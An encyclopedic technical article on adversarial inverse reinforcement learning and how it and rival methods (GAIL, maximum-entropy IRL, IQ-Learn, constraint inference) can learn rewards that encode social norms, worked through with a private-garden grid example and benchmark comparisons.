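# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its use for learning norm-compliant rewards

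## Rewards, norms and learning from demonstrations

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that uses recordings of an expert to produce a reward function, a numerical score that the expert's behaviour appears to maximise. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and tested it on simulated control tasks. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the classifier is structured so that the reward can be extracted from it. Fu and colleagues mentioned "socially acceptable" behaviour as hard to specify by hand. Some researchers have since recorded people or agents who respect a social norm and used AIRL to try to learn a reward that makes a new agent respect it too.

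### The decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

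Suppose an agent moves up, down, left or right on a three-by-three grid. It starts on the left tile of the middle row, and its goal is the right tile. The tile between them is a private garden, but nothing physically stops the agent from walking through it. Each step gives a reward of −1, with a further −c if the step begins on the garden tile, and the episode ends at the goal. The direct route through the garden takes two steps, while going around by the top or bottom row takes four. In *Norm Inference in Social Dilemmas*, a master's thesis at Bologna, Biancacci applied AIRL to a similar but larger grid of 17 by 17 cells, which a wall divides into two private areas.

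A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from there on, and an optimal policy has the highest value possible. With γ = 0.9, the route through the garden has a value of −1.9 − 0.9c from the start tile, and the route around it has a value of about −3.44. The optimal policy therefore avoids the garden only if the penalty c exceeds 1.71.

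People are not optimal in this strict sense, and a single careless step across the garden would refute a model that assumed they were. The usual remedy is to reward the agent for randomness as well. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the model then treats lapses as random mistakes, so that every recorded sequence keeps some probability. The agent now maximises the expected value of

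Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where H is the entropy of the policy in that state, −Σ π log π, which is large when the agent spreads its choices evenly.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the solution. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, with the entropy bonus for later states included. In each state the agent picks the action probabilities that maximise average Q plus entropy. Setting the derivative to zero makes the log-probability of each action equal to its Q, up to a constant that is the same for all actions. This gives three equations:

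Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The last of these is a softmax policy, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q, and only differences in Q between actions affect the probabilities. If Q is 3 higher for going up from the start tile than for going right, the agent goes up about twenty times as often. The soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), equals log π(a|s). Econometricians separately derived the same choice probabilities by adding a random shock to each option's payoff, and Kang proves that the two models are the same under suitable normalisation.

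### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from someone assumed to behave well. Fu and colleagues point out that this problem is ill-defined, because many policies can explain the same demonstrations and many rewards can explain the same policy.

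Suppose ten people walk round the garden and all take the top row. A policy that always takes the top row fits the recordings, and one that takes it nine times in ten also fits, though less closely. The recordings contain no information about what anyone would do on the bottom row. Maximum-entropy methods choose the most random policy among those that match the demonstrations on certain features. Gleave and Toyer justify matching features by noting that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that matches their expected totals earns exactly what the demonstrator earned. The result therefore depends heavily on which features are used. If they are the number of steps and the number of steps in the garden, the most random matching policy splits evenly between the top and bottom rows, although nobody took the bottom row.

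The ambiguity about rewards is harder to remove, because it remains even for an observer who knows the policy exactly. Under strict optimality it is very wide: a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and any c above 1.71 keeps the agent out of the garden. Soft optimality narrows it, since a larger penalty makes lapses rarer and their frequency therefore carries information about its size. But the three equations above rearrange to

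r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

An observer can estimate log π from behaviour, but not V. For any choice of tile values, the equation gives a reward under which the observed policy is optimal. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the finite-horizon version as a lemma, with exactly one reward for each choice of values. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) characterise all the rewards that lead to a given policy in a given environment. These rewards differ only by terms built from a function of the state, and adding such terms is called reward shaping.

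A finite set of demonstrations also leaves the reward ambiguous. Some differences between candidate rewards never affect the best policy, but Gleave and Toyer note that many do, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. This is a problem for learning norms, because people who respect the garden never stand in it, so the demonstrations contain no data on the tile that matters most.

### What a norm is

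Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not perform, an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. This demand separates a norm from a habit. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people insist that others do it, while putting milk in coffee is only a habit, however many people do it. Their definition doesn't require sanctions, so it includes norms that nobody has ever needed to enforce. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do include sanctions in their definition in *NormGym*, a benchmark for agents that must learn unfamiliar norms.

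Demonstrations bear on only half of the definition, because they show what people do but rarely what people demand. Someone who watches ten neighbours take the top row cannot tell whether the bottom row is forbidden or just muddy. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) argue that reinforcement learning in general has the same problem, because without further differentiation a reward function mixes personal preferences with community norms, and even sophisticated IRL does not separate them.

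A norm can be an obligation, which requires something, a prohibition, which forbids something, or a permission, which allows something. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, treat a prohibition as an obligation not to act, and a permission as an exception to an obligation that would otherwise apply. For example, "keep out of the garden" is a prohibition, "ring the bell before you pass the gate" is an obligation, and "the gardener may go in" is a permission. Biancacci defines permission more loosely, as usually the absence of a norm. Under either definition, permissions are hard to learn from demonstrations, because a gardener who happens to stay outside has not shown that entry is forbidden.

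Most norms are also conditional. Neufeld and colleagues write O(α|β) for "α is obligatory when β", and count a violation when β holds and α does not. Evidence on how far norms depend on context comes from a 2020 study by Malle, Rosen and colleagues, in which 80 online participants looked at pictures of scenes such as a library or a jogging path and typed what one is supposed to do there, or is not allowed to do. Among the ten most common prescriptions and ten most common prohibitions for each of eight scenes, 70 of 80 prescriptions (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of 80 prohibitions (46%). These figures probably overstate how much norms differ between scenes, since people with sixty seconds to type will name what is distinctive about a place. When another 100 participants judged ready-made lists, they rejected prescriptions borrowed from other scenes only about half the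 time. Still, they recognised the scene's own prescriptions almost unanimously, so norms do depend on context.

With a Markov reward, the context therefore has to be part of the state. If people may cross the garden only when the gate is open, but the recordings leave out the gate, they show only that people cross some of the time. The best a learner can do is to cross some of the time too, whether the gate is open or shut.

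### What it means for a reward to encode a norm

A reward is norm-compliant if its best policy respects the norm. In the garden grid, any c above 1.71 meets this standard. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use a stricter one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, and in the looser of their two versions a reward realises the task when every acceptable policy scores higher from the start state than every unacceptable one. An agent that wanders outside the garden forever without reaching the goal incurs a total penalty of 10 at γ = 0.9, so c must exceed 9 for this compliant policy to score higher than every policy that trespasses. When c is between 1.71 and 9, the best policy is compliant, but a badly trained agent may still score higher by cutting through the garden than by wandering outside it.

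In the tighter version, all acceptable policies must tie for the best score. A reward of −1 on the garden tile and zero elsewhere meets this requirement, because every compliant policy scores zero and every policy that trespasses scores less. This reward encodes the norm but not the task, so it gives the agent no reason to reach the goal. Li and colleagues keep the two parts visible by setting the agent's reward equal to a task reward minus a penalty λ for each sanction. The garden example has the same form, with c in place of λ.

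Some norms cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the instruction "always go in the same direction". Under such a reward, if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is any mixture of the two, which the instruction rules out. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports a broader objection that IRL needs explicit norms alongside it.

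### Why learn norms from behaviour

The case for learning norms rests on those that nobody has written down, since a designer could write the penalty for one garden by hand. Li and colleagues describe a new member of staff at a care home, who must find out where to walk without disturbing residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel, mostly by watching others and noticing disapproval. A care robot would face the same problem. Rewards are hard to write even for tasks that don't involve people. Gleave and Toyer observe that putting a peg in a hole from camera images requires a non-trivial reward function. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, justifies learning norms with AIRL on the grounds that some constraints "might not be easily expressed in a reward function". Even when designers can name the norm, they must still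 set its weight against the task. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes tuning such weights as difficult and slow, because task and norm often conflict.

The NormGym results suggest that language models comply with a norm much more reliably when they are told it than when they have to work it out. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot recall them from training. The model spends 200 steps as a newcomer in a simulated community and then has to complete a task without a single violation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 44.0% of test episodes on familiar layouts when it had to work out the norm, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best among the models that had to work out the norm, at 55.3%.

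In the same experiments, the models' beliefs about the norm improved most after sanctions for their own violations, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. This is a concern for AIRL, which usually learns from compliant behaviour. The result suggests that information about norms is not easy to extract from such behaviour. It does not show that the behaviour is uninformative, because language models reasoning in words learn differently from AIRL, and the human participants said that they relied on watching others or on both kinds of evidence.

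### Three things a project can deliver

The least ambitious thing to learn from demonstrations is a policy that copies compliant behaviour. Trained on the ten neighbours' paths, the policy goes up, right, right and down. If someone blocks the top row, it walks into the obstruction, because it contains no information about why the neighbours went that way.

A learned reward can do no more than reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. Setting V to zero in the rearranged equation leaves r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which scores each action by how likely the demonstrator was to take it. An agent trained on this reward in the original grid will recover the demonstrator's policy exactly. If the top row is blocked, however, the reward still favours moving right from the corner tile, into the obstruction. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics, and report cases in which it only encouraged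 the agent to mimic the expert and failed once the environment changed.

The most useful reward to learn, and the hardest, is one that still produces compliance in a new environment. Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. A penalty on the garden tile still works if the top row is blocked, because a newly trained agent goes by the bottom. But the size of the penalty matters if building works stretch the way round to ten steps, which gives a return of about −6.5. Crossing the garden gives −4.6 with c = 3, so the new agent crosses, but −28.9 with c = 30, so it stays out. Both penalties keep the optimal agent out of the garden in the original grid. Which one is right depends on how strongly the community insists on the norm, which Malle and colleagues treat as a matter of degree, from "frowned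 upon" to "forbidden". Ten walks round a small garden provide little evidence of how strongly it insists.

Disentanglement in this sense also covers only changes in dynamics. If the owner moves the garden to another tile, a penalty on the old tile no longer protects it. For the penalty to apply to the new tile, the state has to describe what makes a tile a garden, and the reward has to depend on that description.

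*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For an agent that will only ever work in one unchanging grid, copying the behaviour may be enough. But claiming that an agent has learned the norm requires tests in which following the norm and following a habit lead to different behaviour. Li and colleagues ran such a test on the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly. They gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm.

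## How AIRL differs from earlier methods

Several methods copy an expert's behaviour more simply than AIRL does. The reason to choose AIRL is that it also returns a reward that can be used for re-optimisation, which means training a new policy from scratch while the learned reward stays fixed. Some earlier methods return no reward suitable for this, and others require the dynamics or the relevant features to be known in advance.

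### Feature matching and maximum margin

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm for cases where the designer knows which features matter but not how much. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The algorithm starts from any policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on the reward those weights give, adds it to the list of policies the expert has to beat, and repeats.

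In the garden grid, let the features be the discounted numbers of total steps and of steps that begin on the garden tile. With γ = 0.9, the walk round the garden has totals of 3.44 and 0, and the walk through it has totals of 1.9 and 0.9. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy that walks through. The expert takes more steps and avoids the garden, so the first weights are +0.86 per step and −0.50 per garden step, scaled so that their squares add up to one. The best policy under these weights wanders outside the garden forever. The next weights must make the expert score higher than both of these policies, so they change to −0.11 per step and −0.99 per garden step. The best policy under the new weights walks round the garden to the goal. Its totals match the expert's, so the algorithm stops.

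These final weights make the garden penalty nine times the step penalty. The recordings are equally consistent with a ratio of three or thirty, and the algorithm reached nine because of the two policies it tried along the way. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but say that its policy will score close to the expert's on that unknown reward.

The weights in this procedure already work as a classifier. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes each round as finding a classifier that separates the expert from every policy tried so far, then searching for a policy that passes as the expert. Adversarial methods have the same structure but use neural networks in place of the weighted sum.

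A wide margin is a poor goal when the demonstrations are imperfect. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report the objection that margin methods assume the expert clearly outperforms every alternative, although real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the expert cared about. If one neighbour in ten cuts across the garden, there may be no weights under which the neighbours' average behaviour scores higher than every alternative.

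### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum entropy IRL in 2008 as a probabilistic alternative, based on soft optimality. When the dynamics are deterministic, the method gives a whole sequence of states and actions, or trajectory τ, the probability

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z,

where r(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. The normalising sum Z adds up exp(r) over every trajectory that the dynamics allow, so that the probabilities sum to one. The method then looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, which means maximising

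(average of r(τ) over the demonstrations) − log Z.

The second term stops the method from giving everything a high reward, since Z grows when the rewards of the alternatives rise as much as those of the demonstrations.

Suppose the garden grid has only three routes and there is no discounting. The top and bottom rows each score −4, and the route through the garden scores −2 − c. If one walker in ten crosses the garden, the demonstrations are most probable at c ≈ 3.5, where the model also gives crossing a probability of one in ten. If nobody crosses, every increase in c makes the demonstrations more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. A few violations therefore help this method estimate the size of the penalty. With perfectly compliant demonstrations, the size depends on whatever cap or regularisation the designer adds.

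Rawat and Rust describe a three-step loop for learning a reward made of weighted features. The algorithm solves the soft-optimality equations for the current weights, calculates how much of each feature the resulting policy collects, and shifts the weights by the difference between the expert's totals and the policy's. It stops when the totals match, so it is still a form of feature matching. In an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

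Calculating the partition function, Z, is the main computational challenge in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, according to *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016). Dynamic programming can calculate Z exactly in a small grid, but it is impractical when there are many states or the states are continuous, and impossible when the dynamics are unknown.

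### Guided cost learning and GAN-GCL

Guided cost learning, from 2016, estimates Z from samples instead. It draws trajectories from a policy that gives each one a known probability q(τ), and uses the identity

Z = E[ exp(r(τ)) / q(τ) ],

where the average is over trajectories drawn from q. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the policy produces some trajectories more often than others.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sampling policy. With c = 3 in the three-route example, Z is 0.043. Suppose the policy takes the top row 98% of the time and each of the other routes 1% of the time. Ten samples that all take the top row give an estimate of 0.019, but if one of the ten takes the bottom row, the estimate is 0.200. If the policy instead takes each route as often as the model predicts, every sample gives exactly 0.043. Guided cost learning therefore keeps training the policy on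 the current reward, with a bonus for randomness, so that its samples approach this ideal. It also mixes the demonstrations into the samples so that the estimate includes good trajectories that the policy has not yet produced. Rawat and Rust made the method practical for continuous control with two further changes. They replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network and gave the policy only a few updates for each update of the reward.

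Finn and colleagues then showed that this procedure is equivalent to a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. In IRL the generator is the policy and the real samples are the demonstrations. The best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is the probability of the trajectory under the expert and q its probability under the policy. An ordinary GAN has to learn this whole ratio. In IRL the policy's own action probabilities are available, so Finn and colleagues insert them and leave only a score f to learn:

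D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ)).

Here π(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ under the policy. The correct f equals the total reward minus log Z, whatever the policy. Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator as an ordinary classifier optimises the same objective as maximum entropy IRL, without calculating Z separately.

Their paper was theoretical. Fu and colleagues were the first to test the method, which they named GAN-GCL, and found that it learned very poorly. They attribute this to the high variance of classifying whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, so small differences compound. If one policy makes each recorded action 10% more likely than another, a trajectory of 100 steps becomes almost 14,000 times more likely. Kang notes that the variance of such trajectory weights can grow exponentially with the number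 of steps. Each trajectory also carries only one label, so fifty demonstrations give the discriminator fifty examples of expert behaviour, however long they are. Fu and colleagues found that the discriminator easily overfits and then gives the policy a poor learning signal.

### Why GAIL returns no reward

Behavioural cloning is the simplest approach if only the behaviour matters. It trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Finn and colleagues explain that errors build up because a small mistake takes the agent to a state unlike those in the recordings, where further mistakes are more likely.

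Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids much of this by letting the learner act in the environment and correcting it wherever it ends up. Its discriminator judges single pairs of state and action, which solves the variance problem, and it has no special structure. The ideal output for a pair is

D(s,a) = d_E(s,a) / (d_E(s,a) + d_π(s,a)),

where d_E and d_π measure how often the expert and the learner visit that pair, with later visits discounted. The learner collects reward for visiting pairs that look like the expert's.

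Early in training, GAIL's discriminator D works as a norm-like signal. A learner that crosses the garden visits a tile the expert never visits, so D is 0 there and the learner receives a large penalty. As the learner improves, its visit frequencies converge with the expert's, and when they are equal D is 0.5 for every state-action pair that either of them visits. Fu and colleagues give this as the reason D is unsuitable as a reward. A new agent trained on it would receive the same reward for all of those pairs. The problem is worse on the garden tile, because neither the expert nor the trained learner goes there. The formula gives zero divided by zero, so the network's output on that tile is arbitrary.

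Saving the discriminator from an earlier stage doesn't solve the problem, because it would describe how the expert differed from the learner at that moment, which depends on the learner's mistakes as much as on the expert's reward. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) call such a reward non-stationary in *f-IRL* and note that researchers discard it after training. Rawat and Rust add that visiting frequencies depend on the dynamics, so any reward built from them also depends on the training environment.

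### What AIRL changes

AIRL combines GAIL's use of single steps with GAN-GCL's structured discriminator. The discriminator classifies one transition at a time, which gives it far more examples than whole trajectories would. Its formula includes the policy's known probability for the action, so the network has to learn only a score f.

The structure matters once training has succeeded. Suppose the expert goes up from the start tile 95% of the time and right 5% of the time, and the learner now does the same. Both GAIL's and AIRL's discriminators then output 0.5 for each action. GAIL's discriminator contains nothing else, but AIRL's can output 0.5 only if f equals the log-probability of each action, which is −0.05 for going up and −3.0 for going right, so the expert's preference can still be extracted from f.

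This score is the soft advantage, so using it as the reward makes the reward depend on the environment's dynamics. AIRL therefore also splits f into a reward term and a shaping term, and the shaping term can absorb the part that depends on the dynamics. GAN-GCL and GAIL have no such split.

### The 2017 imitation benchmark

Fu and colleagues compared the three adversarial methods on four simulated control tasks, one with a pendulum and three with bodies that have to move forward. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, recorded 50 demonstrations, and hid the reward from the learners. The scores below are true rewards averaged over five runs, and higher is better. In the main version of AIRL, the reward could depend on both state and action.

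| Task | Expert | AIRL | AIRL, state-only reward | GAIL | GAN-GCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 | −261.5 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1358.7 | 460.6 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 | −10.6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1642.8 | −670.7 |

AIRL and GAIL each scored higher on two tasks, and Fu and colleagues call the difference between them negligible. That seems fair, although they report averages without a measure of spread, so it's hard to say whether GAIL's 120-point lead on Ant is due to chance. GAN-GCL performed acceptably only on the pendulum. On Swimmer it did no better than random actions, which scored −11.5.

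These results all come from the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, a setup Fu and colleagues compare to "testing on the training set". There, AIRL gives no better behaviour than GAIL. Its advantage appeared only when they changed a maze or a robot's body after training. The state-only version, which they designed for such changes, scored less than half as much as full AIRL on Half-Cheetah, and that loss brings no benefit to someone who expects the environment to stay the same.

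Other researchers have had less success using AIRL for imitation. Ni and colleagues built their own version on a newer reinforcement learning algorithm and found that it performed poorly "even after tremendous tuning", as two earlier papers had also reported. Their test was harder, with one to sixteen demonstrations and a reward that depended only on the state, so their result is compatible with the 2017 scores, but it suggests that those scores depend on having plenty of demonstrations and a favourable set-up. Ni and colleagues also argue that AIRL's sampling weights may be biased, in which case it would only approximate the maximum entropy objective.

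### Non-adversarial rivals

AIRL has two practical drawbacks that later methods try to avoid. Kang points out that it inherits the instability of GANs, whose alternating updates can fail to converge or settle on a poor solution. He also stresses that it is an online method, because the discriminator needs fresh samples from the current policy throughout training. This is a serious restriction for learning norms, since a half-trained learner will break them many times before it learns to comply. A project that involves real people will therefore usually need a simulator.

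IQ-Learn (Garg et al., 2021) needs no discriminator because it learns Q directly. Any Q determines a policy through the softmax rule, and it also determines a reward because the first soft-optimality equation rearranges to r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]. The algorithm fits Q so that the resulting policy matches the expert's. Kang shows that the ambiguity from reward shaping remains, since adding any function of the state to Q does not change the main part of the objective. A penalty that favours small rewards resolves this ambiguity, so the learned reward reflects the designer's choice of penalty as well as the expert's behaviour.

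Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, from Zeng and colleagues (2023), is meant for cases where the learner cannot act during training. It estimates the dynamics from the recordings, then alternates between training a policy inside this estimated model and adjusting the reward to make the recorded actions more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from relying on states that the recordings don't cover. Kang considers this penalty useful but notes that errors in the estimated dynamics carry over to the reward, and that the accuracy guarantees rest on linear assumptions that don't extend directly to neural networks. The penalty also complicates learning norms. In the garden example, it would steer the agent away from both the garden and the bottom row, since the recordings cover neither, so an agent that complied might have learned nothing about the garden.

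Successor feature matching returns to Abbeel and Ng's approach but learns the features from data. The method, introduced by Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, estimates the discounted feature totals the learner will collect, subtracts them from the expert's, and uses the difference directly as the weights of a temporary reward. It trains no discriminator and needs only the expert's states, so a video or motion capture could serve as a demonstration. Given a single demonstration per task, it scored 16% higher on average than its competitors across ten control tasks. The competitors included IQ-Learn and three adversarial methods that learn from states alone, but AIRL was not among them. The temporary reward has the same defect as GAIL's discriminator. When the totals match, the difference is zero and no reward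 is left.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent direct comparison. The paper's own method works in stages, each of which runs only once. It first trains a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. This policy contains information about the slope of the expert's log-probability with respect to the action, which under soft optimality is also the slope of Q. The method uses these slopes to recover Q up to an unknown offset in each state, then determines the offsets and calculates the reward.

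Chen and colleagues tested nine methods on six tasks, with the same number of training steps and five runs each, and measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one. Their method had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for an online form of maximum-likelihood IRL, 0.66 for AIRL, 0.53 for IQ-Learn and 0.47 for offline maximum-likelihood IRL. On a simulated kitchen task, their method took 1.9 hours, including the diffusion policy, while offline maximum-likelihood IRL took 6.8, AIRL 9.6 and IQ-Learn 13.7.

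AIRL still performs reasonably well against the older alternatives, but it is no longer the best or the fastest method for recovering rewards on these tasks. These comparisons may be skewed, because researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Correlation is also an imperfect measure for norm learning. Shaping can lower it without changing the best policy, and a reward that correlates well overall can still be wrong on the one tile where the norm applies.

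None of the newer methods removes the underlying ambiguity without drawbacks or extra assumptions. According to Kang, none of AIRL, GAIL, IQ-Learn and offline maximum-likelihood IRL has all four of these properties: a single simple objective, guaranteed convergence with neural networks, the ability to recover action-dependent rewards when the dynamics are random, and no need to estimate the dynamics. The alternative he favours requires a different assumption, that the designer already knows the reward of one action in every state.

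AIRL is a sensible choice when a project needs a reward that can be re-optimised under changed dynamics, has a simulator in which violations do no harm, and has recordings that include the expert's actions. If the environment will stay the same, GAIL or successor feature matching reproduces the expert's behaviour with a simpler method. If the learner cannot act in the environment during training, only the offline methods can be used.

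| Method | Needs besides expert states | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Expert actions | A policy |
| Maximum margin | Known features; a way to train a policy for any weights | A policy that scores close to the expert; weights that may differ from the expert's |
| Maximum entropy IRL (classic form) | Expert actions; known features and dynamics; a small, discrete set of states | A policy and a reward |
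| Guided cost learning | Expert actions; an environment to act in | A policy and a reward |
| GAN-GCL | Expert actions; an environment to act in | In theory a policy and a reward; poor results in practice |
| GAIL | Expert actions; an environment to act in | A policy |
| AIRL | Expert actions and next states; an environment to act in | A policy and a reward, which can transfer to new dynamics under certain conditions |
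| IQ-Learn | Expert actions and next states | A policy and one of many matching rewards, which a penalty selects |
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | Expert actions and next states; enough data to estimate the dynamics | A policy and a reward, both subject to errors in the estimated dynamics |
| Successor feature matching | An environment to act in | A policy |
| Loop-free IRL | Expert actions and next states; further recordings from a simple reference policy | A reward, with offsets that depend on a penalty |

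## Collecting demonstrations that show the norm

A set of recordings can be large enough to teach a task and still contain almost no information about a norm, depending partly on the kind of norm. A camera can record someone carrying out an obligation, but following a prohibition means not doing something, and people usually have reasons unrelated to norms for not doing something.

### Forbidden, pointless or impossible

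If neighbours have to ring a bell before they pass the gate, ten recordings of them passing it will each contain a ring. The rings are good evidence of a norm but not proof, because all ten neighbours also step onto the goal tile, which no norm requires. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe a procedure that identifies obligations and prohibitions separately. It infers each person's goal and treats a step as a possible obligation only if it occurs every time someone pursues that goal. A planner then lists other ways of reaching the same goal, and anything that appears in those alternatives but never in a recording becomes a possible prohibition. They warn that having few recordings produces many false obligations.

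Prohibitions are harder to show because people also avoid places for other reasons. If we add a yard behind the start and a shed with a locked door to the garden grid, all ten neighbours still take the top row. They avoid the garden because the norm forbids it, the yard because it leads nowhere, the shed because the door won't open, and the bottom row because it is muddy, though anyone may use it. All four have zero visits, so visit counts alone don't show which one is forbidden.

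To separate these cases, a learner needs to know what the neighbours stood to gain. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the task reward is known and look for the prohibitions that would make the recordings most probable. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the model allows three routes, each with or without one detour into the yard. Under this model, 79% of walkers would be expected to cross the garden. Forbidding the garden makes each recorded walk 4.7 times as likely, which is strong evidence for the norm. Each walk becomes only 14% more likely if the yard is forbidden instead, since few walkers would go there anyway.

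The bottom row shows the limits of this approach. Once the garden is forbidden, the model predicts that half the walkers will use the bottom row, so forbidding that too doubles the likelihood of each recorded walk. The threshold in Scobee and Sastry's experiments corresponds here to an improvement of about 10%, so their method would forbid the garden, the bottom row and the yard. If a single neighbour had taken the bottom row, the method would not forbid it, because it never forbids anything that a demonstrator did. In their simulated grid, false prohibitions became rarer as demonstrations were added. The method also missed a real prohibition on a diagonal move that no sensible walker would have chosen.

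Knowing the task reward isn't enough to distinguish norms from physical limits. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both as constraints. A designer who mistook both for norms would needlessly limit a more powerful car to 4 m/s².

More recordings of the same kind may not help. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated an orchard in which three experienced agents followed five norms while a newcomer watched and weighed up 68 candidates. The newcomer knew what the others wanted, so it could notice when one of them passed up an apple. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real, down from 47% a quarter of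 the way through. Some of the false norms were variants of real ones, and others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting that dirty. It also assigned a probability of only 0.4 to a real obligation, paying the cleaner, probably because the farmer often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time.

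AIRL is in a weaker position than these methods because it starts without a task reward. It also labels everything the learner does as non-expert behaviour, so each visit the learner makes counts against the place visited, whether that is the bottom row or the garden. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) is more cautious and treats tempting behaviour that no expert showed as unlabelled, not as forbidden. Such methods belong to inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which Liu, Xu and colleagues define in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) explains that work of this kind often takes the reward as given because it is hard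 to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both.

A project can get around this by recording the task where the norm doesn't apply. Scobee and Sastry similarly learned a reward from people crossing an empty floor, then used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle to work out where it was. The method found the obstacle, along with three spurious constraints. For the garden, this would mean recording the neighbours' routes before the tile became private.

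### Recording the context

To learn a norm that depends on context, the learner needs demonstrations in which the context varies and is visible to it. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that separates the context from the state. The state describes the task, such as a robot waiter's position. The context describes what determines which norms apply, such as which guests want a drink. The method learns one reward function for the task and one for each norm, all defined on the state alone. It also learns an activation function, a small neural network that uses the state and the context to assign each reward function a weight. The weights sum to one, and the agent follows either the weighted total or the reward function with the highest weight.

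This separation saves computation. A 15 by 15 room has 225 positions, and five guests who each do or don't want a drink give 32 contexts. Merging the two gives 7,200 states. By Guo and colleagues' formula, the computation for each update grows with the square of the number of states, so merging increases it about a thousandfold. Their method instead solves a 225-state problem for each norm, so computation grows in proportion to the number of norms.

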